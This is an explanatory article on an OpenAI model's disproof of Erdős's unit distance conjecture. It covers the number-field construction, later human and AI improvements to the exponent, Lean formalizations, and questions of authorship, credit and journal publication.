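# Publication and authorship of OpenAI's AI-generated unit distance proof

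## The unit distance result and the texts that report it

The unit distance problem in geometry is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart when n points are placed in the plane. The mathematician Paul Erdős raised it in 1946 and conjectured an answer that most experts came to believe. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that one of its unreleased general-purpose reasoning models had disproved the conjecture. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and found it correct. It is harder to decide how such a proof should be published and under whose name, because journals expect a paper to have human authors and no human found this argument.

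### The problem and its bounds

The unit distance problem asks for the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. For large n, a line gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n, since nearly every point in the grid has four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

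A square grid can have many more than 2n unit pairs if its spacing is less than 1. In a large grid with spacing 1/√65, two points are at distance 1 when the numbers of horizontal and vertical steps between them have squares that add up to 65. Ignoring order and sign, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Each gives eight vectors, because the two numbers can be swapped and either can be negative, so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance 1. Since each pair is shared by two points, the grid has close to 8n unit pairs.

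The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. A product of t different primes of this kind gives 4 · 2^t vectors, so multiplying by 17 to get 1105 doubles the count to 32. But the vectors also get longer (√1105 is about 33), and the grid has to be wide enough to hold them. A grid of n points is wide enough for a product of roughly log n / log log n such primes. This gives Erdős's lower bound of n^(1+c/log log n) unit pairs for some arrangements, where c > 0 is a fixed constant.

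If that exponent were exactly 1, the number of pairs would grow in proportion to n. It exceeds 1 by c/log log n, where log is the natural logarithm. Log log n grows without limit but extremely slowly (it is about 5.4 at n = 10^100), so the excess shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the number of pairs in the grid grows only slightly faster than linearly.

Erdős thought that no arrangement could do substantially better than the grid. He stated this in two forms, both recorded in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026). In the strong version, the count is at most n^(1+C/log log n) for some fixed C and all large n, which would make the grid optimal apart from the value of C. In the weaker version, the upper bound is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. Later texts vary in which version they quote, but the new construction refutes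 both.

The proven upper bounds were much weaker. Two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points, so two points of the plane never have more than two unit neighbours in common. From this Erdős got an upper bound of O(n^(3/2)), meaning at most a constant times n^(3/2). In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered it to O(n^(4/3)), and nobody has improved that exponent since. For a million points n^(4/3) is a hundred million, so a large gap remained between the grid's count and the proven limit.

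Most mathematicians expected the upper bound to be lowered to match the grid construction. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, recount that Erdős consistently believed the conjecture, and that he offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and had raised the prize to $500 by 1995. There was also some evidence for the conjecture. Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had shown that for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, n points have at most n log₂ n pairs at unit distance.

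The new theorem is that there is a fixed number δ > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs. Because δ is fixed, C/log log n eventually drops below it for any C, so when n is large enough the new arrangements have more unit pairs than any of the grid's type. Infinitely many n are enough to disprove the conjecture, since it was a claim about every large n. The model proved this by replacing the flat grid with lattices in more and more dimensions, which it built from number fields (extensions of the rational numbers) and projected onto the plane.

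The model proved that δ exists but did not calculate its size. A simplified version of the argument gives a δ of about 6 × 10^(−38), and Sawin raised this to 0.014. The true exponent could still be anywhere from 1.014 to 4/3. Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* (2026) that the arrangement is too difficult to draw even for a small number of points.

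### The texts and who signs them

The announcement, which OpenAI published under its own name, links to a proof, a companion paper and a version of the model's reasoning. The proof document contains an earlier text, and Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, wrote a further paper on his own. Not counting the announcement, these five texts have quite different author lines.

- The model's answer is the original solution, a dense argument of about three pages. Nobody signs it. OpenAI prints it inside the manuscript and states that the wording is verbatim, from before any automated grading or rewriting.
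- OpenAI's manuscript is OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*. The author line reads "OpenAI" and gives no person's name. The company describes the text as a human-edited exposition of what the model produced, with references, reorganized proofs and explanations that came afterwards. It takes the strong form of Erdős's conjecture as its target, as did the prompt, which was itself AI-written.
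- The abridged chain of thought is OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. A chain of thought is the running text that a reasoning model generates while it works. This document has no author line, and OpenAI labels it a "rewritten summary". It begins with the grid calculation above and tries a long series of alternatives before it arrives at number fields.
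- The companion paper is *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Nine mathematicians sign it: Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt, Will Sawin, Arul Shankar, Jacob Tsimerman, Victor Wang and Melanie Matchett Wood. They give a joint proof, shorter than OpenAI's, and then each contributes a separate section of comments.
- Sawin's paper has Sawin as its only author. It contains the exponent 1.014.

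The two papers by outsiders differ on who proved the original theorem. Alon and colleagues attribute it to an internal model at OpenAI, while Sawin credits a team at OpenAI and names three of its members.

Press coverage is confusing about whether OpenAI released the model's original output. Scientific American reported that no external expert had seen it, and Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years* says that OpenAI did not release it. Yet the manuscript includes three pages that OpenAI presents as the original output. The reporters probably meant the full chain of thought, which OpenAI released only in rewritten form, though they may have missed those pages. Readers have only OpenAI's word that the printed answer is unaltered.

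### What happened when

- 16 April 2026: Bloom, who edits a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, includes this one in a blog post on the top ten.
- Early May: OpenAI's team gives the model the problem. Scientific American, writing on 21 May, puts this two weeks earlier. The companion paper's bibliography lists a web page that its writers consulted on 9 May, so the outside mathematicians were probably at work within days.
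- 20 May: OpenAI makes the announcement and releases its manuscript, the companion paper and the abridged chain of thought. The companion paper and Sawin's paper also go up on arXiv, the online archive where mathematicians post new work, before the month is out.
- 21 May: people on two mathematics forums start to improve on Sawin's exponent, several of them with ChatGPT's help. By about 25 May the best claim is 1.0358. An online table of bounds, *Erdős unit distance exponent*, lists every figure above 1.014 as unverified.
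- 31 May: Bloom publishes a blog post connecting the construction to the sum-product conjecture, another problem of Erdős's. He, Sawin and two colleagues disprove that conjecture for real numbers with similar techniques.
- June: follow-up papers begin to appear, among them *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026). On 8 June Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, reports for Science News that the result is correct but strains the norms for checking proofs and crediting ideas.
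- 3 July: the mathematician Terence Tao publishes a blog post digesting the constructions.
- 1 August: OpenAI releases ten more AI-generated results, in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and lists five papers by other researchers that followed the unit distance proof.

Mathematicians have also been formalizing the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Morrison submitted a formal statement of the theorem in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, with OpenAI's manuscript as its source. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists a repository that assembles a formal disproof of the conjecture.

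By early December 2026, no journal was known to have accepted any of the five texts. In July, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) still cited the companion paper as an arXiv preprint. This is fairly weak evidence about the texts' actual status with journals. Half a year is not long for a mathematics journal, and an acceptance can appear on an author's own publication list for some time before anyone else notices it.

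### How a mathematics paper gets published

A mathematician with a new proof normally writes it up and posts it as a preprint, usually on arXiv, whose moderators screen papers but do not referee them. Anyone can then read and cite it. The mathematician also submits the paper to a journal, where an editor may ask an expert or two for a quick opinion on whether the result is important enough. If the replies are encouraging, the editor picks referees to go through the argument in detail, which often takes many months. The referees report back, the author makes corrections, and the editor accepts or rejects the paper.

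Acceptance does little to spread the result, since everyone interested has usually read the preprint by then. It does add a judgment from people the author did not choose.

Experts have checked the unit distance proof, but not through peer review. In his section of the companion paper, Litt writes that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney at OpenAI asked him to check the solution because he knew some of the number theory, and that he was soon convinced. Wang adds that the checking went smoothly partly because the argument fits into a few pages. These checks are strong evidence that the proof is right, and formal verification makes the evidence stronger. Unlike in peer review, however, OpenAI chose the people who checked its own proof, and nobody had to decide for a journal whether the paper was fit to publish as it stood.

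Readers use the author line to know whom to credit and who has to answer for a wrong step or a missing source. When a person finds a proof and writes it up, the same name serves both purposes, so nobody needs to think about the difference. The order of names usually carries no information in mathematics, and the companion paper lists its nine signatories alphabetically.

In its August release, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the ten new manuscripts but said that its system had generated the mathematical arguments and that claiming human authorship for such proofs would be a misrepresentation. The May manuscript fits that position, since it lists "OpenAI" as a corporate author in place of individual names. A reader who finds a mistake knows which company to write to, but can't tell from the author line which person, if any, has undertaken to defend the proof.

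Arguments about the case often mix several separate questions, and answering one often doesn't settle the others. Merit is whether the result is correct, new and important enough for a good journal. Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, among the most selective journals in the field, if a human had submitted it. Eligibility is whether a journal's rules allow it to consider a text produced this way, and an excellent paper can be ineligible. Authorship concerns who may be listed as an author, which under most journals' rules requires accountability as well as a contribution. Credit is recognition for having produced the result, and a model, or the people who built and ran it, can receive credit without being listed as an author. Attribution of sources concerns the earlier mathematicians whose ideas the proof uses. Wood objects that OpenAI's paper did not properly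 reference some closely related work, and her objection does not depend on who should be listed as an author.

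## How the proof changed between the model's answer and the published papers

The internal model produced the first complete proof. OpenAI staff, other AI tools and outside mathematicians then rewrote, simplified and sharpened it. The documents record most of these contributions, some only in footnotes.

### From the prompt to the manuscript

In a "Statement on AI Use" in its manuscript, OpenAI describes how it got from the problem to the paper. An AI system wrote the problem statement, and the internal model answered it. An AI grading pipeline assessed the answer and indicated high confidence that it was correct. People at OpenAI started to read it closely only after this. They checked and rewrote it with AI assistance and sent a draft to outside mathematicians, including several number theorists, who confirmed the proof. People then edited the text into the published manuscript.

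The prompt states the strong form of Erdős's conjecture and asks for a proof either that some constant C works or that none does. It doesn't hint at which is true or suggest a method. It also says that partial progress, such as an upper bound better than n^(4/3), would not count. OpenAI notes in the manuscript that such a bound would be a major advance, so the warning was probably meant to stop the model from returning an easier result.

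The model proved more than the prompt required. To refute the strong form, the excess in the exponent only has to exceed C/log log n for every constant C, so it can still shrink to zero as n grows. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, an unsigned paper hosted by Anthropic, contains a refutation of this weaker kind, with an excess of c · log log log n / log log n. That would have satisfied the prompt, but it is compatible with Erdős's more cautious n^(1+o(1)), which the model's fixed δ rules out.

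OpenAI writes that the model solved the problem "in a completely automated fashion", which fits what happened between the prompt and the grading. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company was evaluating the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so someone first had to choose the evaluation and start it. Sawin names Lijie Chen as the person who used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney as the people who verified the answer.

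*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, the companion paper, gives a slightly different account in a footnote. The nine mathematicians write that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then refined the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two accounts are compatible, but the footnote makes it clearer that people steered the rewriting. "One shot" probably means a single answer with no follow-up prompts. That answer could still have been one of many, and OpenAI doesn't say in the manuscript how many the model produced before one passed the grader. The company did later measure how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing time.

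So the text had at least three versions: the model's answer, the draft that went to outside mathematicians, and the final manuscript. OpenAI's announcement doesn't link to a separate copy of the draft. According to a footnote in the companion paper, "AI proof" and "GPT proof" mean the refined file, so when Arul Shankar calls the proof "quite well written up" in that paper, some of the praise belongs to the people who worked on the wording.

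The mathematics changed very little between the answer and the manuscript. Both use the same sequence of number fields, counting argument and final formula for δ. The manuscript adds references, explanations and one new corollary, which refutes a related 1997 conjecture by Erdős and Peter Fishburn about sets where every point has many equidistant neighbours. The printed answer has small typographical errors that the surrounding text lacks, such as missing braces around sets and stray commas in formulas. These are weak evidence that OpenAI pasted the answer in unedited.

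Outside mathematicians checked the proof, but not all nine people who signed the companion paper checked it independently. Litt knew the relevant number theory, but Gowers says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, and he comments on AI's capabilities instead.

### How the proof works

Erdős's grid can be restated in complex numbers. A grid point with coordinates (a, b) becomes the number a + bi, called a Gaussian integer, where i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes can be factored in the Gaussian integers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1, so adding it to any point moves that point by exactly one unit. The prime 13 gives (5 + 12i)/13 in the same way. As in the grid count above, each further prime of this kind doubles the number of such steps, but it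 also makes the denominator larger, which requires a finer grid with more points.

Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) gives a rough calculation comparing the number of neighbours each point gains with the number of points required. The calculation uses t primes of size about T and a number system of degree D, meaning that each number in it needs D rational coordinates. The Gaussian integers have degree 2. Under optimistic assumptions, the construction has n ≈ T^(Dt/2) points, and each has about 2^(Dt/2) neighbours at unit distance. The number of pairs is then roughly n^(1 + log 2/log T).

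The exponent no longer depends on D or t, only on the size of the primes. Erdős kept the degree at 2, so he could get larger sets only by using more primes. As the small primes run out, T grows and the exponent falls towards 1. The model instead kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow, so T and the gain in the exponent stay the same however large n becomes.

Sawin's section of the companion paper explains why this was easy to miss, though it looks simple in hindsight. Replacing the Gaussian integers with another fixed number system of the right type gives Erdős's bound again, whatever the degree. That result doesn't suggest that a growing degree would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from a varying family of systems of bounded degree. He writes that he also thought of increasing the degree, but that this is a "very scary dynamic" and often fails.

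In the rewritten chain of thought that OpenAI released, the model's early attempts included adding up arbitrary unit vectors, which gives only about ½ n log₂ n unit-distance pairs. The model also tried roots of unity and powers of (3 + 4i)/5, but neither beat the grid. It then noted that the best point sets might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and turned to number fields. Shankar, who read the chain of thought, reports that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample and worked quite methodically once it had the crucial idea.

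Turning the rough calculation into a proof takes four steps.

**Growing number fields.** The elements of a number field have conjugates. In the field containing √2, for example, the conjugate of a + b√2 is a − b√2. The model starts with a field L of degree f whose elements have only real conjugates, and adds i to get a field K of degree 2f. Each element of K then has f complex values, one from each pair of complex conjugates. Listing them as coordinates turns the integers of K into a lattice, a regular grid in f complex (or 2f real) dimensions. Fields of this kind are called CM fields, and they are useful because an element with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them.

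The proof constructs many numbers of absolute value 1 using primes that split completely in K. Such a prime breaks into 2f different factors, the most that the degree allows, and these form f conjugate pairs. With t such primes there are tf pairs, so there are 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from each pair. But unique factorization can fail in K, and the factors are then ideals, which behave like the multiples of a number even when no such number exists. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, called the class number h(K). Dividing one ideal by another in the same class gives an actual number.

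The model therefore uses the pigeonhole principle. If 2^(tf) ideals fall into h(K) classes, some class contains at least 2^(tf)/h(K) of them. Dividing each of these by one fixed member of the class gives a number α, and dividing α by its complex conjugate gives a number of absolute value 1. These final quotients are all different, and their denominators divide Q², where Q is the product of the t primes.

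None of this helps if the class number h(K) is as large as 2^(tf). A theorem of Minkowski bounds h(K) by H^f, for some fixed H, if the field's root discriminant stays bounded. The discriminant measures how widely spaced the lattice of integers is, and the root discriminant is the discriminant to the power 1/degree. The root discriminant normally grows with the degree. To prevent this, the model uses an infinite class field tower, a sequence of ever larger fields, each containing the one before, that all have the same root discriminant.

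Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that such towers exist. By their criterion, if d generators are enough to build the symmetry group of the whole tower and r relations are enough to define it, the group can be finite only when r is greater than d²/4. A group with many generators and few relations must therefore be infinite, so the tower never stops.

The model builds a cubic field from ℓ primes. The group of its tower has d ≥ ℓ − 1 generators and at most a constant number more relations than generators. The t chosen primes must split at every level, which adds three relations per prime. The model takes t to be about d²/100, so there are roughly d + 3d²/100 relations in total, which is below d²/4 for large d. Since t grows like ℓ² and log H only like ℓ log ℓ, 2^t is greater than H when ℓ is large enough. Then γ = t log 2 − log H is positive, and there are at least e^(γf)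 numbers of absolute value 1.

The lattice is infinite, so the model keeps only the points inside a window, a product of f discs of radius R, and projects them to the plane. Adding one of the special numbers to a lattice point moves every coordinate by exactly 1. If R is large, each disc overlaps almost entirely with a copy of itself shifted by 1, so enough points stay in the window. An averaging argument shows that some position of the lattice gives at least e^(γf/2) ordered pairs per point.

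Finally, the model keeps only one coordinate of each point, which puts the points in the ordinary plane. The points stay distinct because a nonzero element of a field never has a conjugate equal to zero, and each special step still has length 1. The number of points, n, is at most e^(Bf) for a fixed B, so e^(γf/2) is at least n^(γ/(2B)), a fixed power of n. The model takes δ = γ/(4B), which is small enough to absorb a factor of ½, and lets f grow.

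### What the outside mathematicians simplified

Victor Wang suggested using 2-towers, as Sawin records in a footnote. Each step in a 2-tower is an extension whose degree is a power of 2, whereas the degrees in the model's tower are powers of 3. Using powers of 2 allows a construction from square roots, which is easier to write down.

In the companion paper, the nine mathematicians call the model's reason for using 3 unclear and point to a line in the chain of thought about "nuisances" with 2-towers. But the model's answer includes a reason in parentheses, which is that 3 avoids "dyadic infinite-prime issues". The fuller explanation in the manuscript is that a real field can become complex only through a symmetry of order 2, which a group whose size is a power of 3 does not have. The model's fields therefore stay real automatically, while the companion paper has to impose this as an extra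 condition. The nine may have overlooked the parenthesis, or the refined file they read may no longer have contained it.

Sawin found a larger simplification after reading the proof. The model's proof needed many split primes because it used each factor once. Sawin uses a single prime p and takes high powers of its factors. Each conjugate pair P and P̄ gives k + 1 products P^a · P̄^(k−a), for a = 0, 1, ..., k, instead of two choices. The f pairs together give (k + 1)^f choices, so k only has to be large enough for this number to exceed the class number. The choice of k does not affect the tower, so the proof no longer needs the careful comparison between ℓ² and ℓ log ℓ.

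The companion paper calls that part of the AI argument "unnecessarily subtle". It also notes that earlier work by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna gives towers with infinitely many split primes, so even the many-prime version could have been easier.

The nine organize their proof around two general lemmas. One turns a suitable lattice into a set of points in the plane, and the other produces numbers of absolute value 1 from split primes. The complete proof takes about four pages, compared with 18 for OpenAI's manuscript including its appendix and references. The model's own answer is even shorter, but much harder to read. The nine thank ChatGPT for finding a convenient reference for a bound on the class number.

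Bloom writes in the companion paper that the original proof was completely valid and that people at OpenAI and elsewhere significantly improved it. The documents support both claims.

### Why the first explicit exponent was so small

The companion paper includes a worked example that starts from the six primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 and uses 101 as the single split prime. The tower's group has five generators and at most six relations. That is just few enough relations for the tower to be infinite, since six is less than 5²/4, or 6.25.

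The root discriminant of every field in the tower is at most r = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 · 17 = 510510. The class number reduces the gain from the (k + 1)^f choices by a factor of up to r² per unit of f, and the spacing of the lattice reduces it by another factor proportional to r. To outweigh both losses, with the constants included, k + 1 has to exceed 18r³/π, or about 7.6 × 10^17.

The exponent then comes out as 1 + A/B, where

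- A = log((k + 1)π/(18r³)) measures how far the choices outweigh the losses
- B = log 36 + 4k log 101 bounds the logarithm of the number of points, per unit of f.

The nine take the smallest k that works, so k + 1 is 18r³/π rounded up to a whole number. The rounding adds about 0.67, so A is about 0.67 divided by 7.6 × 10^17, or 8.8 × 10^(−19). B is about 1.4 × 10^19, mostly because the denominators include 101^(2k). Dividing A by B gives 6.24 × 10^(−38), the figure in the companion paper.

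Much of this smallness is unrelated to the method. Tripling k would raise A to about log 3 and only triple B, so the same formula would give roughly 2.6 × 10^(−20), with almost half of the zeros removed. The nine had no reason to make this change, since any positive number disproves the conjecture. The rest comes from generous bounds, which force k to be about as large as r³.

### How Sawin reached 1.014

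To get a reasonable exponent, Sawin sharpened every step of the argument. The most important change was probably the choice of primes. The earlier proofs required primes that split completely, and in the fields that make the tower infinite, the smallest such primes tend to be very large. Sawin allowed primes to split only partly. This gives fewer factors per prime, but it let him use 22 primes between 2 and 179, including 2, 3, 5 and 7. Small primes lead to a much better exponent, as Tao's formula with log T in the denominator would suggest.

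Several other changes reduce the losses. Sawin

- builds the lattice from a well-chosen ideal in place of the full ring of integers, which avoids some very large denominators
- replaces the class number by the relative class number, h(K) divided by the class number of the real field inside K, and uses a sharper bound on it by Stéphane Louboutin
- stops dividing each number by its complex conjugate, and controls the lengths in another way
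- starts the tower from a quadratic field, which gives a much smaller root discriminant for the same set of primes.

The tower in his final example uses the 13 odd primes from 3 to 43. His version of the Golod–Shafarevich condition requires 13 + 22 + 1 = 36 to be at most 12²/4, which is also 36, so he cannot add another prime. The exponents k range from 50 for the prime 2 down to 6 for the largest primes, whereas the companion paper needed nearly 10^18. The fraction corresponding to A/B is now 3.8822/275.055, which gives δ = 0.014114.

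Sawin's paper is about as long as OpenAI's manuscript, and he says that he did not optimize the numbers very carefully. He also proves that, without improvements to two of his lemmas, this way of combining lattices with the pigeonhole principle can't give an exponent above about 1.243. Even the best choice of fields and primes would therefore fall short of the upper bound of 4/3.

### Later improvements and formal proofs

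The first improvements that people posted online in the following days came from choosing different primes. According to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a contributor called mlewko kept Sawin's argument but used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to find larger sets of primes, replacing sets of 13 and 22 primes with sets of 74 and 1,082. This raised the exponent to 1.03184. Another contributor, spiderduckpig, swapped a few primes for tiny gains, then reached 1.0333 by changing the Golod–Shafarevich step.

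Naslund combined that change with several improvements to Sawin's lemmas, working partly with ChatGPT, and got an exponent of 1.03583. All of these figures are unverified, though in July Tao gave 0.03583 as the current lower bound for the exponent's excess over 1. Tseng's exponent of 1.03158935 is lower, but Tseng claims it for every sufficiently large n, while the original theorem covers only infinitely many n.

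Tao also describes a simpler construction, found with the help of the Mythos AI, that proves a weaker theorem. It builds its fields from square roots of medium-sized primes and needs no infinite class field tower. The number of primes and the degree both grow, and the excess in the exponent is c/log log log n, which shrinks to zero, but more slowly than Erdős's c/log log n. Restoring the Golod–Shafarevich towers recovers the full result. Tao remarks that one can easily imagine someone finding this version first and then refining it into OpenAI's.

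Formal verification has covered nearly all of OpenAI's proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a version of the manuscript's argument in 14,831 lines of Lean, produced by an AI pipeline. This version assumes two earlier results: an input from Golod–Shafarevich theory and Shafarevich's bound on the number of relations. Both statements were compared by hand with the cited sources. A separate formalization, made with Aleph Prover, has about 33,000 lines and relies on the same two results. Mathematicians have used both results for decades, so there is very little room for doubt.

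A formal disproof without such gaps exists for the strong form of the conjecture alone. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* is a Lean version of a one-page argument by L. Alpöge, and it depends only on Lean's standard axioms.

### Who contributed what

The table lists each contribution with the document that records it. Later sections cover whether any of these contributions is enough for authorship.

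| Contribution | Contributor | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Lijie Chen | Sawin |
| Problem statement | An AI system | OpenAI's manuscript |
| Fixed primes with growing degree, and the first complete proof | The internal model | The model's answer, in OpenAI's manuscript |
| First assessment of the answer | An AI grading pipeline | OpenAI's manuscript |
| Verification at OpenAI | Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney | Sawin |
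| Rewriting of the answer | People working with Codex | Companion paper |
| Outside verification | Daniel Litt and other mathematicians | Companion paper |
| References, explanations and reorganized proofs | Human editors, unnamed | OpenAI's manuscript |
| 2-towers in place of 3-towers | Victor Wang | Sawin |
| One split prime in place of many | Will Sawin | Companion paper |
| Shorter complete proof and δ ≈ 6.24 × 10^(−38) | The nine signatories, with a reference found by ChatGPT | Companion paper |
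| Exponent 1.014 | Will Sawin | Sawin |
| Exponents from 1.0318 to 1.0358, unverified | mlewko, spiderduckpig and Naslund, partly with ChatGPT | *Erdős unit distance exponent* |
| Lean version of the manuscript's proof | An AI pipeline and, separately, Aleph Prover | *Beyond the Library* |

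## Whether the result meets the standard of a leading journal

### What Gowers and his colleagues recommended

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Gowers imagines the *Annals of Mathematics* receiving the paper from a human author and asking him for a "quick opinion". In that case, he writes, he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation". He adds that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that.

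Gowers's statement is about a quick opinion, which addresses a result's importance and comes before detailed refereeing. He doesn't have the number theory for a detailed assessment, so he was relying on other people for the proof's correctness. He also assumes a human author, which sets aside whether the journal's rules would let it consider the actual manuscript. Scientific American went further, writing in its subheading that the proof "would likely be published in math's top journal" if humans alone had done it. Gowers was describing only his own recommendation, and editors often get conflicting ones.

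Tsimerman's endorsement is in some ways stronger. He would accept the work "for any journal without hesitation", whoever wrote it, and he knows the number theory and had tried the problem himself. Alon calls the solution an outstanding achievement and the construction elegant and clever. Shankar calls the proof "a clean execution of a very beautiful idea". Neither mentions journals, nor do the other five signatories when they assess the result. The two explicit recommendations to publish both come from comments on a breakthrough, which people tend to write more generously than referee reports.

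Gowers's comparison with earlier AI proofs also covers only results up to May. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another famous problem.

### Who checked the proof

A referee first has to establish that the proof is correct. OpenAI recruited its outside checkers privately. Gowers first heard of the result on a Zoom call with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, and the next morning he and the other eight signatories received an email about it.

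Journal referees can normally recommend rejection anonymously. OpenAI knew who its checkers were and quoted several of them in its announcement. A company that picks its own checkers could choose people likely to be friendly, and if they found a serious error, it could announce nothing.

There is little sign that this distorted the outcome. According to Scientific American, the nine wrote their comments without the company's direct involvement, and the comments include complaints about missing citations and about how AI companies use mathematicians' work. The nine also wrote out a complete proof of their own and put their names to it, which referees rarely do. If the main argument were wrong, it would embarrass nine well-known mathematicians as well as OpenAI.

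One of the nine, Tsimerman, has since gone to work for OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that he announced the move in July, on the day he received the Fields Medal. There is no public evidence that he was discussing a job when he wrote his comments in May. Still, an editor would want to know about the move, and it makes his verdict slightly weaker evidence than it seemed at the time.

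The checking fell short of refereeing mainly on matters other than correctness. A referee can hold up a paper until the author fixes its references or rewrites an obscure passage. The outside mathematicians had no such power over OpenAI's manuscript, and Wood's complaint about its citations appeared on the same day as the manuscript.

### The complete Lean proof

Since June, the case for the proof's correctness has no longer depended on who checked it, because a complete formal verification now exists.

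The first Lean versions assumed two older theorems without proof. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) describes how the company's system started with about 30 such assumptions and reduced them to two. Lean could then confirm that the counterexample follows from the two theorems, but not that their Lean statements matched the textbooks. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reviewed the statements and found errors, which the system corrected in a second round.

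Referees also assume that cited theorems are correct. *Beyond the Library* makes this comparison to explain why its own system takes earlier results as given, noting that reviewers examine the proofs in a paper but generally don't re-verify everything it cites. A formal check of the rest of a paper can be stricter than a referee's. When *Beyond the Library* applied its system to five papers from a leading conference in theoretical computer science, the system found a gap in one of the published proofs.

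On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a Lean version of the whole argument that assumes only the axioms of mathematics. In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard writes that Alexeev steered Sol, then a new OpenAI model, which produced 1.2 million lines of code in three weeks. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, took nine years to reach 2.3 million. The research group Epoch AI attributes the length mainly to a deep result that the 18-page manuscript could cite but Mathlib didn't yet contain. Proving it required formalizing large parts of global class field theory, which Buzzard says had seemed like a fantasy a year earlier.

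Buzzard ran the code on his own machine, in a sandbox in case it was malicious, and found that it did prove hard theorems about number fields. Other people can repeat the check. *Erdos90*, a GitHub repository hosted by the user plby, contains a formal proof of the counterexample and essentially the version that went to the lean-eval benchmark. Morrison had submitted a formal statement of the theorem for that benchmark.

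An OpenAI employee produced the formal proof with an OpenAI model, but this matters little because Lean applies the same rules whoever runs it. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. Morrison's is only a few lines long and has the same meaning as the main theorem of OpenAI's manuscript. The theorem is now very unlikely to be false. But Lean does not check whether a theorem is new, interesting or readable, and leading journals reject most correct papers on grounds like these.

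### How important the result is

There is little doubt that the question is important. Alon believes that every combinatorial geometer has thought about it, and that many mathematicians in other areas have spent at least some time on it. It was the only discrete geometry problem on Bloom's top-ten list.

People disagree about whether the result meets this standard. Bloom asks whether an AI-generated proof has taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and in this case whether they now understand discrete geometry better. His answer is "a moderated yes". He thinks the construction shows that number theory is much more useful for such questions than anyone suspected, and that the number theory involved can be very deep. But he expects some people in the field to be disappointed, because the proof contains no powerful new geometric tools or unexpected structural results. A proof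 that Erdős was right would probably have needed both.

An upper bound has to hold for every arrangement of points, so proving one usually means understanding something about all of them, while a counterexample needs only one family of arrangements that works. Bloom writes that he was less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less surprised still when he saw that the construction was a natural, though far from trivial, generalization of Erdős's grid.

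Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the method to two related problems. The first is the distinct distances problem, which is to find how few different distances n points can have between them. Larry Guth and Nets Katz nearly settled it by proving a lower bound of about n/log n, within a factor of √log n of what the grid achieves. Beating the grid with number fields would again require many small primes with special behaviour. Each such prime at least doubles the number of choices in the unit distance problem, per unit of the field's degree, but in the distinct distances problem a prime p helps only by a factor of 1 + 1/p. The product of these factors over all primes up to k is roughly log k, while using the towers that supply the primes loses a factor exponential in roughly √k. The second problem, unit distances in three dimensions, presents a similar but worse difficulty.

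The method has spread to other problems. Bloom predicted that number theorists would soon look at other open problems in discrete geometry, and he was in the group that soon refuted the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. That conjecture says, roughly, that a finite set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products, and it remains open for integers. In August, Quanta Magazine called the unit distance proof influential partly for this reason. The case for the proof's importance is therefore stronger than it was when Gowers wrote, although he was already willing to recommend it.

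### Whether experts could have found it

Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the nine would have found the counterexample if they had come together a month earlier to look for one and had spent as long on it as the nine later spent reading the AI's solution. But she doesn't think this was about to happen. Without the model's proof, she writes, nobody had a particular reason to look for a counterexample or assemble such a group, and the experts might not have agreed to take part.

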